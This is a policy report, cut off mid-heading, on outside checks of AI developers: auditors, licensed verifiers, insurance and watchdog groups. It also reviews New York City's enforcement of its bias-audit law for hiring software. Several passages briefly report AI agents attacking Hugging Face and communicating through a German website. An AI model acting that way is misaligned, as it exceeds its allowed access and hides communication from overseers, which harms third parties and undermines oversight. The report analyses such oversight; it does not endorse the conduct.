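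Financial audits, credit ratings and AI safety tests may differ most in who wants them to be accurate. Shareholders lose money when accounts are wrong, so they have a reason to demand good audits. Buyers of rated bonds were less demanding, because rules restricted many banks and pension funds to highly rated securities, and generous ratings let them buy ones that paid more interest. Most of the people whom an unsafe AI model could harm have no contract with its developer and no say in who tests it. Anthropic's stock-market listing would add shareholders who worry about lawsuits and scandals. But shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so they would want less spent on preventing a catastrophe than the public would.

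## Auditors, licensed verifiers and insurers paid by AI developers

Six AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Each will choose and pay its own auditor, as listed companies do, but no equivalent of the PCAOB, which inspects listed companies' auditors, will inspect these auditors' work. A bill in Congress would make the largest developers hire verifiers licensed by the government, and one legal scholar wants insurers to do the checking. The developer would probably pay under all of these schemes, so how strict the checks are would depend a lot on what the auditor, verifier or insurer loses by being lenient.

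### The White House accord

The promise to hire auditors comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement that Trump and six companies signed on September 29. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, although Elon Musk signed for his AI company, xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. The company puts controls on its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. A committee of independent directors receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

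The accord contained no dates. On December 3 the companies agreed on some, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Much of what would make an audit useful is still undecided.

| Question | What the companies have agreed |
|---|---|
| When must they hire an auditor? | By December 31, 2026 |
| What does the auditor check? | Whether the company's controls work, with no detailed scope |
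| Who qualifies as an auditor? | Nothing |
| Who gets the report? | A committee of the company's board, with no stated duty to publish |
| When must the audit be complete? | Nothing |
| What happens if a company breaks its promise? | No penalty |

Oddly, the companies must hire auditors a month before their controls have to meet any minimum standard, and they will write that standard themselves. They "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by January 31. Few auditors could finish a serious review by then, so the committees will probably discuss plans rather than findings at their first meetings.

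*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a White House statement that the auditor will "monitor model safety". That could mean anything from a permanent team inside the company to an annual visit. Early reports of the deadlines named no auditors.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define independence or say how to handle conflicts of interest. She gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then audits them. The auditor might also agree to a narrow scope, and customers might then mistake a limited finding for approval of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before the work starts, and independent review of auditors' work.

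Desai's company sells AI audits, so strict entry requirements could protect it from cheaper competitors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also written by an auditor, openly argues that rules would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both are probably right despite their financial interest, given the poor results of Gujarat's cheap audits.

The scope of an audit matters as much as the auditor's independence. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the New York Times reported OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. An auditor who only tested the company's current controls could easily miss ignored warnings like these, while one who could read emails and interview staff would have a good chance of finding them.

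Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Investors might still sue a company that broke its promise if it had misled them about its audits, and directors who had ignored a written warning would be in a weak position after an accident. But these risks give the audits force only if the auditor is willing to put the warning in writing.

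### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would legally require outside checks on companies that train models above a certain size, with more duties for larger companies. A "large" developer, which has had revenue above $50 million over three years and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year to check that it followed the framework. A "very large" developer, which has had more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body with a government licence, to judge whether the framework and the company's safety work were good enough.

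The public can learn from the yearly audit whether a company keeps its promises. The verifier has to decide whether those promises are adequate, which is much harder and leaves more room for leniency. Under the bill, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a verifier could justify approving a risky model by estimating its benefits optimistically.

#### Who chooses, who pays and who is independent

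A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the verifiers. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, methods and staff qualifications, and the Under Secretary would have to find every element adequate before granting a license. The developer would then choose a licensed verifier. The bill's only requirement here is that the developer "shall retain" one, so presumably the developer also pays.

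A verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. If all its customers were AI developers, it is hard to see how it could be financially independent. The bill leaves this problem to regulations that the Under Secretary has 180 days to write. These must cover verifiers' funding and staff, but the bill doesn't say whether a verifier may sell consulting to a developer it assesses, or get most of its income from one client.

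The rules for the yearly audit are stricter than those for verifiers, although the audit is the less important check. The bill itself bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the audit's result. Applying both rules to verifiers would be an easy improvement.

#### Reporting and enforcement

Verifiers would have much stronger rights than METR had at OpenAI. A developer would have to give them unredacted records and access to its staff and systems. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the developer and the government at the same time. Within 30 days the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. Breaking a suspension order could cost $10 million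 a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill is weaker on serious faults that aren't emergencies. The developer would have 14 days to say what it would do about the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. A developer that refused access or didn't respond could be fined up to $1 million a day, but declining to fix the fault isn't on the list of punishable violations. Unless the Under Secretary used the power to require fixes by regulation, a developer could truthfully report that it was ignoring the advice and face only bad publicity.

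The smaller fine might not worry a frontier developer much either. A year-long violation would cost at most $365 million, about two days of Anthropic's spending.

State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and could sue developers themselves. This is a useful safeguard in case the federal government loses interest, as the PCAOB's enforcement record suggests it might. But if the federal government brought its own case over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait.

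#### Money for the licensing office

The bill would charge large developers a fee, but only to cover registering them. The bill provides no money for licensing verifiers, reading their reports or rechecking their work. Congress would have to appropriate that money separately, and it has left the existing testing centre with about $10 million a year. Adding a few words to the bill would extend the fee to cover licensing.

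The lack of money could stop the system from starting. Very large developers must hire a verifier beginning one year after the Under Secretary first licenses a verifier with room for clients. If the office had too few staff to review applications, or the Commerce Secretary disliked the idea, the one-year countdown might never begin. The plan to assign credit raters failed in a similar way after Congress left the decision to the SEC. A fixed starting date would be safer, with government testers doing the work if no verifier was ready.

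The bill is unlikely to become law soon. Trump opposes federal AI legislation and Congress is at an impasse, according to Duball. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, a member will have to reintroduce it.

### Connecticut and California

Some states have tried a different approach, in which developers seek certification because it helps them in court. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) describes a pilot that Connecticut enacted in the spring and a California bill, SB 813, that failed this session. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea.

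| | FRONTIER Act | Connecticut's pilot | California's SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the verifiers? | Under Secretary of Commerce | Consumer-protection department, up to five | State attorney general |
| Why would a developer use one? | The law requires it | Certification helps in court | Certification protects against lawsuits |
| Does it protect the developer from liability? | No | Partly | Yes, if it meets the verifier's standards |
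| Status | Introduced in July 2026 | Law | Failed |

A voluntary scheme has to offer developers something, but a bigger reward also gives them more reason to look for an easy verifier. If a developer has a 1% chance each year of facing a $10 billion claim, full protection is worth $100 million a year, and the developer would gladly pay a verifier several million dollars more for a certificate it was sure to get. Weil adds that the threat of being sued gives a developer a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and that protection removes this reason for anything the certificate doesn't require.

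Connecticut's partial protection gives developers less reason to look for a lenient verifier, and a market limited to five verifiers is easier to supervise than an open one. But a developer could still shop among the five, as bond issuers do among rating agencies, unless the state made it disclose every verifier it had approached.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own auditing duties on developers. Connecticut's pilot might survive, since it seems to offer certification without requiring it, but a court would probably have to decide.

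### The case for regulatory markets

These schemes build on a 2019 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. In their "regulatory markets", the government sets the results it wants and licenses private regulators, and companies must buy oversight from one of them. Clark and Hadfield argued that legislators lack the technical knowledge to turn public demands into detailed rules for AI. Self-regulation isn't a solution either, because it leaves companies unaccountable to the public.

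Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, proposes a version he calls "private governance" and likens to bank supervision. Fathom, a non-profit, has turned his version into model legislation and supported SB 813.

The pay gap is one of the best arguments for private verification, because a private verifier could pay whatever its clients' fees allowed. It could also change its tests as soon as they stopped working, without waiting for a legislature. Competition might improve the tests too, since a verifier that found a cheaper or less intrusive way to meet the same standard as its rivals would win more clients without being more lenient.

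But this kind of competition works only if the government can tell whether a verifier has met the standard. For common harms, such as chatbots giving dangerous medical advice, it could count the cases. Catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose the models approved by a careful verifier have a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, while those approved by a lenient one have a 1% chance. After five years, the lenient verifier would still have a 95% chance of a clean record, compared with 99% for the careful one. The government could learn almost nothing from their records about which of the two to trust.

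### Can the government keep verifiers honest?

Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks competition among verifiers will make them lenient. A verifier needs repeat business from the developers it certifies, and a developer will look for the most lenient verifier. Credit-rating agencies had this problem, and the evidence from both ratings and Gujarat suggests he is right to worry.

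Supporters of licensed verifiers reply that the government can take away a lenient verifier's licence. Weil answers that this requires a public body that can second-guess technical judgements and stand up to powerful companies. If the government could create such a body, he says, there would be much less reason to hire private verifiers.

He is only partly right about expertise, because checking a sample takes fewer people than doing all the work. Suppose five very large developers each need 20 full-time verifiers, or 100 in total. An office that repeated a fifth of their work would need about 20 people. At the $456,000 per head estimated for the US testing centre, that would cost about $9 million a year, compared with about $46 million for doing everything inside government. The 20 would have to be as good as the verifiers they checked, so hiring them would still be hard, but easier than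 hiring 100.

The FRONTIER Act would also let the office use outside expertise. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings, and a second licensed verifier could carry it out. If these assessments were ordered at random, they would work much like Gujarat's backchecks. They would work less well if the developer also chose the second verifier, which the bill doesn't rule out.

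His point about independence is much stronger, because officials in a small office need as much courage as those in a big one. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, and the Commerce Department has lost two directors of its testing centre in a few months. Officials would also find it harder to revoke a licence if there were only two or three verifiers, just as prosecutors hesitated to destroy another big audit firm after Andersen collapsed.

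It may be simpler for the government to do the assessments itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a developer's own policy blueprint, suggests that this could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier labs. The $46 million would be less than AISI's budget, so the US could afford it. But government testers, though independent of developers, depend on politicians. CAISI's halt to public reports isn't encouraging, and a private verifier with a legal duty to report might be harder to silence.

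### Bounty pay and vigilant pay

Another way to keep verifiers honest is to change how they are paid. In *Both eyes open*, Paolo Bova and colleagues model two schemes: "bounty" pay for each unsafe company caught, and "vigilant" pay, which a regulator loses if the government finds that it missed something.

Companies learn how careful their regulator is and adjust to it. If they behave safely whenever a careful regulator is watching, that regulator has nobody to catch and earns no bounties. A slightly lenient regulator attracts bad behaviour, catches some of it and earns bounties, so the government ends up rewarding regulators for having unsafe clients.

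Here is an example with invented numbers. A careful verifier finds 80% of faults and a lenient one finds 20%. Careful work costs an extra $2 million per developer. The bounty is $10 million for each unsafe developer caught. Vigilant pay is also $10 million, but the verifier loses it if a missed fault comes to light, as half of them do. The table gives the verifier's average earnings per developer after the extra cost of careful work.

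| Developer's behaviour | Bounty, careful | Bounty, lenient | Vigilant, careful | Vigilant, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts corners only if the verifier is lenient | −$2m | $2m | $8m | $6m |
| Always cuts corners | $6m | $2m | $7m | $6m |
| Always behaves safely | −$2m | $0 | $8m | $10m |

In the first row, the careful verifier loses $2 million under bounty pay because it spent that much on its work and caught nobody. Under vigilant pay, it keeps the whole $10 million, or $8 million after costs. The lenient verifier misses 80% of the faults, and the government discovers half of those, so the verifier loses its pay 40% of the time and earns $6 million on average.

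Bounties work well in the second row, where developers are reckless no matter who is watching. In the last row, neither scheme rewards verifiers for careful work. This does no harm while every developer is safe, but the verifiers may have become lazy by the time a reckless developer appears.

#### Discovering what the verifier missed

Vigilant pay depends on the government finding out about missed faults. For developers that adapt to their verifier, as in the first row, careful work pays when

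q × m × S > k,

where q is the chance that a missed fault comes to light, m is the share of faults that a lenient verifier misses, S is what the verifier loses, and k is the cost of being careful. With the numbers above, q has to be more than 2 / (0.8 × 10), or 25%. If only 10% of missed faults came to light, the verifier would need to have more than $25 million at stake.

It's hard to know whether 25% is realistic for AI. An accident can reveal a missed fault, but most faults won't cause one, and if the fault is catastrophic, an accident would reveal it too late. The government would still need something like Gujarat's backchecks. It would also have to decide whether a competent verifier should have found the missed fault, and verifiers would surely dispute its decisions.

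The FRONTIER Act has a version of the vigilant incentive. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if a model it verified turns out not to have been safe enough. The verifier keeps its licence if it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate fix, and the developer was to blame for not making it. This rule is sensible because it protects a verifier that reports a fault, even if the developer doesn't fix it.

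A licence could be worth far more than one fee. If it represented $50 million in future profits, the chance of discovery would need to be only 5%. But the government pays the regulator in Bova and colleagues' scheme, whereas under the bill the developer would choose the verifier and probably pay it. Suppose being careful also gives a verifier a 50% chance of losing a $10 million client to a more lenient rival. Careful work then costs the verifier $7 million instead of $2 million, so letting developers choose their verifiers raises the required chance of discovery from 5% to 17.5% in this example.

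The licence rule may also encourage defensive reporting. A verifier that listed every weakness it could think of would be safe from revocation, because any later failure would probably be on the list. Officials could then have trouble telling the serious faults from the trivial ones. They might reduce this problem by requiring verifiers to rank their findings and penalising them if a disaster came from something they had ranked as minor.

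Under the bill, victims of a catastrophe could hold a verifier liable only by proving, with "clear and convincing" evidence, that its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A verifier that was careless would owe nothing, even for billions of dollars of property damage. A cap on damages would also protect small firms, but would give them more reason to be careful than near-total immunity does.

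### Compulsory insurance

Weil would make developers carry liability insurance and let the insurers act as verifiers. An insurer pays for harm the developer causes, so it loses money if it underestimates the risk and loses the client if it charges too much. It can raise the price for a developer that is hard to evaluate, or make coverage conditional on fixing a fault. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay their claims, but wouldn't have to judge which models were safe.

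For example, suppose an insurer provides $2 billion of cover and expects a 2% chance of paying it all in a given year. It has to charge at least $40 million to break even. If tests show that better containment of AI agents would halve the risk, the insurer can offer a discount of up to $20 million, and the developer will take the precaution if it costs less than the discount.

This could also help independent evaluators. An insurer could hire a group like METR, which would then work for someone who wanted an accurate answer. The developer would still pay indirectly, through its premium, but it would choose only the insurer, not the evaluator. It would want the cheapest policy that satisfied the law, so legislators would have to specify which harms a policy must cover. Otherwise, insurers could exclude the worst ones.

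#### Precedents

Supporters of private verifiers often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Manufacturers pay for its tests, and the system works well. Weil replies that UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who paid when buildings burned. The manufacturers that pay UL today also have a reason to want honest tests, because people don't buy appliances that might electrocute them. An AI model can attack a company that has never done business with the model's developer, so pressure from customers is weaker.

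He prefers the example of American car insurers. Nearly every state requires drivers to have insurance, and the insurers jointly fund an institute that rates cars for safety, including on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Insurers also created inspection systems for boilers and long refused to cover aircraft that weren't airworthy.

Insurers can cover major AI accidents before they have much data on losses, by starting with a cautious price and adjusting it. They covered satellites before there was any record of satellite losses, and nuclear reactors before one had melted down. Some already cover AI on a smaller scale. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and Lloyd's underwriters back policies for losses from chatbots' mistakes. Desai also describes a new offering from the main American accountants' body and the AI Underwriting Company, which combines a standard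 audit of a company's controls with quarterly tests of its AI agents.

These precedents show that insurers will take on new risks, but not that they always judge them well. The insurer AIG had its own money at stake when it guaranteed mortgage securities before the financial crisis, and the US government had to rescue it. Weil accepts that having money at stake isn't enough and wants rules on insurers' capital. Officials would still need a rough estimate of how much an AI accident could cost in order to decide how much capital is enough.

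Insurance also depends on liability law. An insurer pays only if its client would have to, and American courts haven't settled when a developer is responsible for what its AI does. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball, and OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack. If developers usually won such cases, premiums would be low and insurers would have little reason to examine developers' safety closely. The Institute for Security and Technology makes the related point that liability for severe harm would give a developer's other obligations consequences.

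#### Losses too large to insure

Insurance's biggest weakness is that it covers only losses an insurer can pay. If a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. But an insurer whose policy is capped at $2 billion expects to pay only $2 million a year. A precaution that removed the whole risk would be worth $1 billion a year to the public but would save the developer only $2 million a year in premiums.

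Raising the limit would help only up to a point. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and he accepts that no private pool of capital could cover a loss that big. The federal backstop for terrorism insurance caps total payouts at $100 billion a year, 0.6% of the COVID-19 estimate. For the most extreme risks, he says, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect.

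He also argues that mostly the same precautions, such as securing a model against theft, containing it during tests and monitoring its agents, would reduce both ordinary and catastrophic losses. This is convincing for hacking, where small incidents are already common and insurers can learn from them. It is less convincing for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because there might be no small losses to learn from before the first large one.

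One of his proposals for larger losses would make every frontier developer pay a share of the cost of a catastrophe that any of them caused. American nuclear operators have had a similar arrangement under the Price-Anderson Act. Developers would then have a reason to care how safe their rivals were, and some of them know enough to judge their rivals' safety. But Price-Anderson also limits the nuclear industry's total liability, and AI developers would surely ask for the same limit in return.

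Weil would also let courts award punitive damages after a near miss, based on the catastrophe that could have happened. The developer would then pay for extreme risks before a disaster, while it still had the money. Courts would have to estimate how likely the disaster had been, which would be mostly guesswork. They would also have to learn about the near miss, and a developer facing huge damages would have a strong reason to hide it.

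## New York City's law on bias audits of hiring software

New York City has enforced a law requiring independent audits of AI hiring software since July 2023. Employers or software vendors choose and pay the auditors, much as AI developers will under the White House accord. The audits are far simpler than an audit of a frontier developer, because they mostly compare how often a tool favours applicants of different sexes and races. Even so, few employers have published their audits, and the city agency in charge has missed most of the likely faults in those it checked.

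### What the law requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or promotion in the city, if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, has defined this narrowly. The software is covered only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

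An employer can't use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website, including the number of applicants and the source of the data. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The auditor can't have helped to develop, sell or use the tool. During the audit, they can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either, though the audit fee evidently doesn't count as one. The city doesn't license or approve auditors, and employers can keep the same one for as long as they like. Gujarat's old system had stricter formal rules, since its auditors needed a certificate and had to stop auditing a plant after three years.

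The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so a year of violations could cost an employer about $547,000. Even a terrible audit result isn't a violation, so the employer can publish it and keep using the tool unless someone takes action under the ordinary laws against discrimination.

### The impact ratio

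The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = (share of a group that the tool selects) / (share of the most selected group that it selects).

The department's rule includes an invented example of a tool that picks people for interviews. These are four of its 14 groups.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
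| White women | 385 | 197 | 51.2% | 0.98 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though it isn't proof. Only the last group's ratio is below 0.8, and one more successful applicant would have raised it to 0.90. Because ratios for small groups are unstable, auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must still publish the group's size and selection rate.

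Some tools give every candidate a score instead of selecting a few. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the overall median. This measure can hide a lot of bias. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1, but if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those 20, no woman gets an interview.

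The audit also doesn't have to cover age or disability. *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of the law, mentions that the first federal settlement over biased hiring software involved a system that automatically rejected older applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

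### How many employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell students searched for audits as a job seeker might. In October and November 2023, they spent up to half an hour on the website and job listings of each of 391 employers, chosen at random from a list made up largely of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. The study found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Eleven employers had published both. The share with audits was also 5% among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time.

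The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer without a visible audit might not use hiring software, or might have decided that its software falls outside the law's definition. It might have put the audit somewhere hard to find, or told candidates about the tool by email. It might also never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or be hiding a bad result. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, a situation the study calls "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

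Some employers probably hid bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below that. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the audit. One employer in New York had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began searching. This evidence is not conclusive, since the interviews were about auditors' general experience and the published reports left out a fifth of the ratios because the groups were small.

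Employers have a strong reason not to publish their audit results, because anyone suing them for discrimination could use a low impact ratio as evidence. If an employer has a 1% chance of paying the maximum fine for a year's violations, its expected fine is about $5,500. Its lawyers could easily decide that a discrimination suit is the bigger risk.

The auditors in Gujarat falsified their readings, whereas some auditors in New York seem to have accurately reported unfavorable results to their clients, who then withheld them. Requiring auditors to send every report to the city would help with this problem and cost very little, while a stricter test of auditors' independence would not help.

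Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports, covering 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten, had a public audit, although some of the others may not use such hiring software in New York.

### The Comptroller's review

In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

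The department mostly waited for complaints. It also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether the results were properly made public. Nobody has established that all 17 were real breaches, but even if only half were, the department would have missed most of them.

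The department made a more basic mistake in choosing which companies to review. It took them from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union publications that listed companies with public audits, so it couldn't find any employer that had broken the law in the most obvious way, by publishing nothing.

The complaints system barely worked. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and 75% of them never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer they were accusing. The department received very few real complaints and didn't investigate why.

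The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had little technical expertise of its own. In June 2025, Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the City Council that the department was "not a subject matter expert" in AI or discrimination, and that the city had given it no new resources to fill this gap when the law passed (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). The department had 399 staff and a budget of about $75 million (citymeetings.nyc, *DCWP's budget, staffing, and key performance indicators for FY2026*, 2025), but it also had to license more than 45,000 businesses.

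Lack of skill doesn't fully excuse the department. The city's technology office had agreed to help, and the department had a formal enforcement workbook, but it used neither when it assessed possible violations. The Comptroller's staff, judging by their usual work, aren't AI specialists either, so careful reading may have been enough to find many of the 17 problems.

### What the city has changed

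The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt. It promised to track complaints properly, train staff, consult the technology office and monitor whether employers repeat their audits each year. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about. It also wouldn't commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

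The department defended its reliance on complaints by saying that it had limited resources and that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second point is weak because the department had hardly looked for such evidence.

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, now lists what people can report and lets them complain online without an account. In August 2026, the page still said that the department "will begin enforcement" in July 2023.

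The bigger changes came with Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026. His commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and says algorithmic decision-making is one of Levine's early priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that in October he set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws.

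City & State New York (2026) reported in May that Mamdani had pledged 180 more posts over about three years, 77 of them in the first. But the department also needs staff for work unrelated to hiring software. Streetsblog NYC's *Mamdani’s Regulatory War on Delivery Apps Under Threat Amid Budget Crunch* (2026) reported Levine as saying that enforcing one new law, on when apps can cut off their workers, would take 34 people. That is nearly half of the first year's posts. One of his deputies said it was taking six months to turn a complaint into an investigation.

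Promised improvements in enforcing the hiring law have mostly not happened yet. As late as August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation told employers in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) that enforcement could tighten quickly if the department carried out the recommendations. The New York City Council has also ordered a study of how these tools affect employees, in *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026). If the study counts how many employers use the tools, outsiders will finally be able to compare that number with the number of published audits.

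### Which problems money would solve

More money would most easily fix the shortage of skilled staff. One reviewer spending two days on each of the 44 reports that Gerchick and colleagues found would finish in under five months. At the department's average budget per employee, that reviewer would cost about $188,000 a year. The department would also have to make sure its staff used the workbook and asked the technology office for help, but it could have done that without a bigger budget.

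More money would partly solve the department's reliance on complaints. A rejected applicant usually has no idea that software ranked them, particularly if the employer broke the law by not telling them. Better handling of 311 calls wouldn't change that, so the department needs to look for violations itself. Checking 391 employers' websites for half an hour each, as the students did, would take one person about five weeks.

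But the reviewer would then have a list of several hundred employers with no audit, and couldn't tell which of them needed one. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement. The department can clearly read public websites. WilmerHale says the commissioner can issue subpoenas, but it is describing the department's general consumer-protection work. If that power doesn't extend to the hiring law, extra inspectors will achieve little against an employer that stays silent.

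Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and they don't have to tell anyone what they decided. Money would do almost nothing to change that. The city could require every large employer to declare which hiring software it uses and how, and could put all the audits in one public register. Employers could still lie, but it is much easier to punish an employer for a false declaration than for saying nothing.

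The narrow definition is also a drafting problem. Suppose an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight in a hiring decision, an interview 40% and references 20%. The score doesn't outweigh every other factor, so the employer needs no audit. If the employer shifts one percentage point from the interview to the score, it must get an audit, though the effect on candidates is practically the same. *Null Compliance* recommends defining the tools by their purpose, whatever weight an employer claims to give them. The FRONTIER Act would avoid this problem because it identifies developers by their revenue and spending, which are harder to argue about.

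The drawback of a broader definition is that more employers would have to buy audits and some would stop using the software. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some have stopped already, even without enforcement. Whether employers stopping is good for applicants depends on how biased the human recruiters are, which the law doesn't require anyone to measure.

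None of these remedies would make employers act on a bad result. Illinois addresses this more directly. Since January 2026, it has banned the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions. Connecticut has passed a law partly modelled on New York's, but it doesn't require audits. From October 2027, employers there will have to tell candidates about the software, and courts will be able to consider an employer's tests for bias when judging a discrimination claim. That gives employers a reason to test and keep good records, whereas New York's law makes an honest audit a legal risk. However, Connecticut employers will still be able to withhold bad results.

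## Watchdog groups, whistleblowers and rewards for finding faults

In New York, 155 students checked far more employers than the city's enforcement department did. People with no official role have also found serious faults at AI developers, such as OpenAI's agents using a German website to communicate. Some belong to campaign groups, some work for the developers, and others test models for a reward. They cost much less than AISI or METR. But they can't order a company to hand over its records, and a company that dislikes what they find may be able to sue them, fire them or close their accounts.

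### The Midas Project

The Midas Project is a small American non-profit, founded by Tyler Johnston, that checks whether AI companies keep their promises, mostly by reading public documents closely. It has tracked quiet changes to companies' safety policies, and in 2025 it and another campaign group published *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of material about OpenAI's governance and its leaders' conflicts of interest.

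The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has made this kind of reading more useful since it took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year to publish a safety framework and comply with it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Anyone can then compare a developer's promises with what it reports having done.

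The Midas Project made its first complaint within weeks. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as a "high" cybersecurity risk. Its framework required extra safeguards against misbehaviour by models with that rating, and the Midas Project said OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The company admitted that the wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test of such independence. The complaint is hard to judge from outside because it depends on an unclear sentence and on tests that only OpenAI could run.

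The second complaint, in September, looks stronger. In May OpenAI had published a new framework, written to comply with SB 53, in which it said it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. One of the four categories was loss of control, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

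OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and the new one explained how its practices fitted particular regulations. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework doesn't assess loss of control. If that is right, pointing to the older framework isn't an adequate answer. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 also requires it to publish a summary of the assessments made under the framework.

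A careful reader could have found the missing tiers in a day or two, so small watchdogs can be very good value. But they can only check what companies publish, and SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less. As Johnston told Forlini, companies choose the rules themselves and only have to follow them. A developer that skips one of four detailed assessments it promised is much easier to catch than one with a vague framework.

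The state hasn't announced a penalty over either complaint. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

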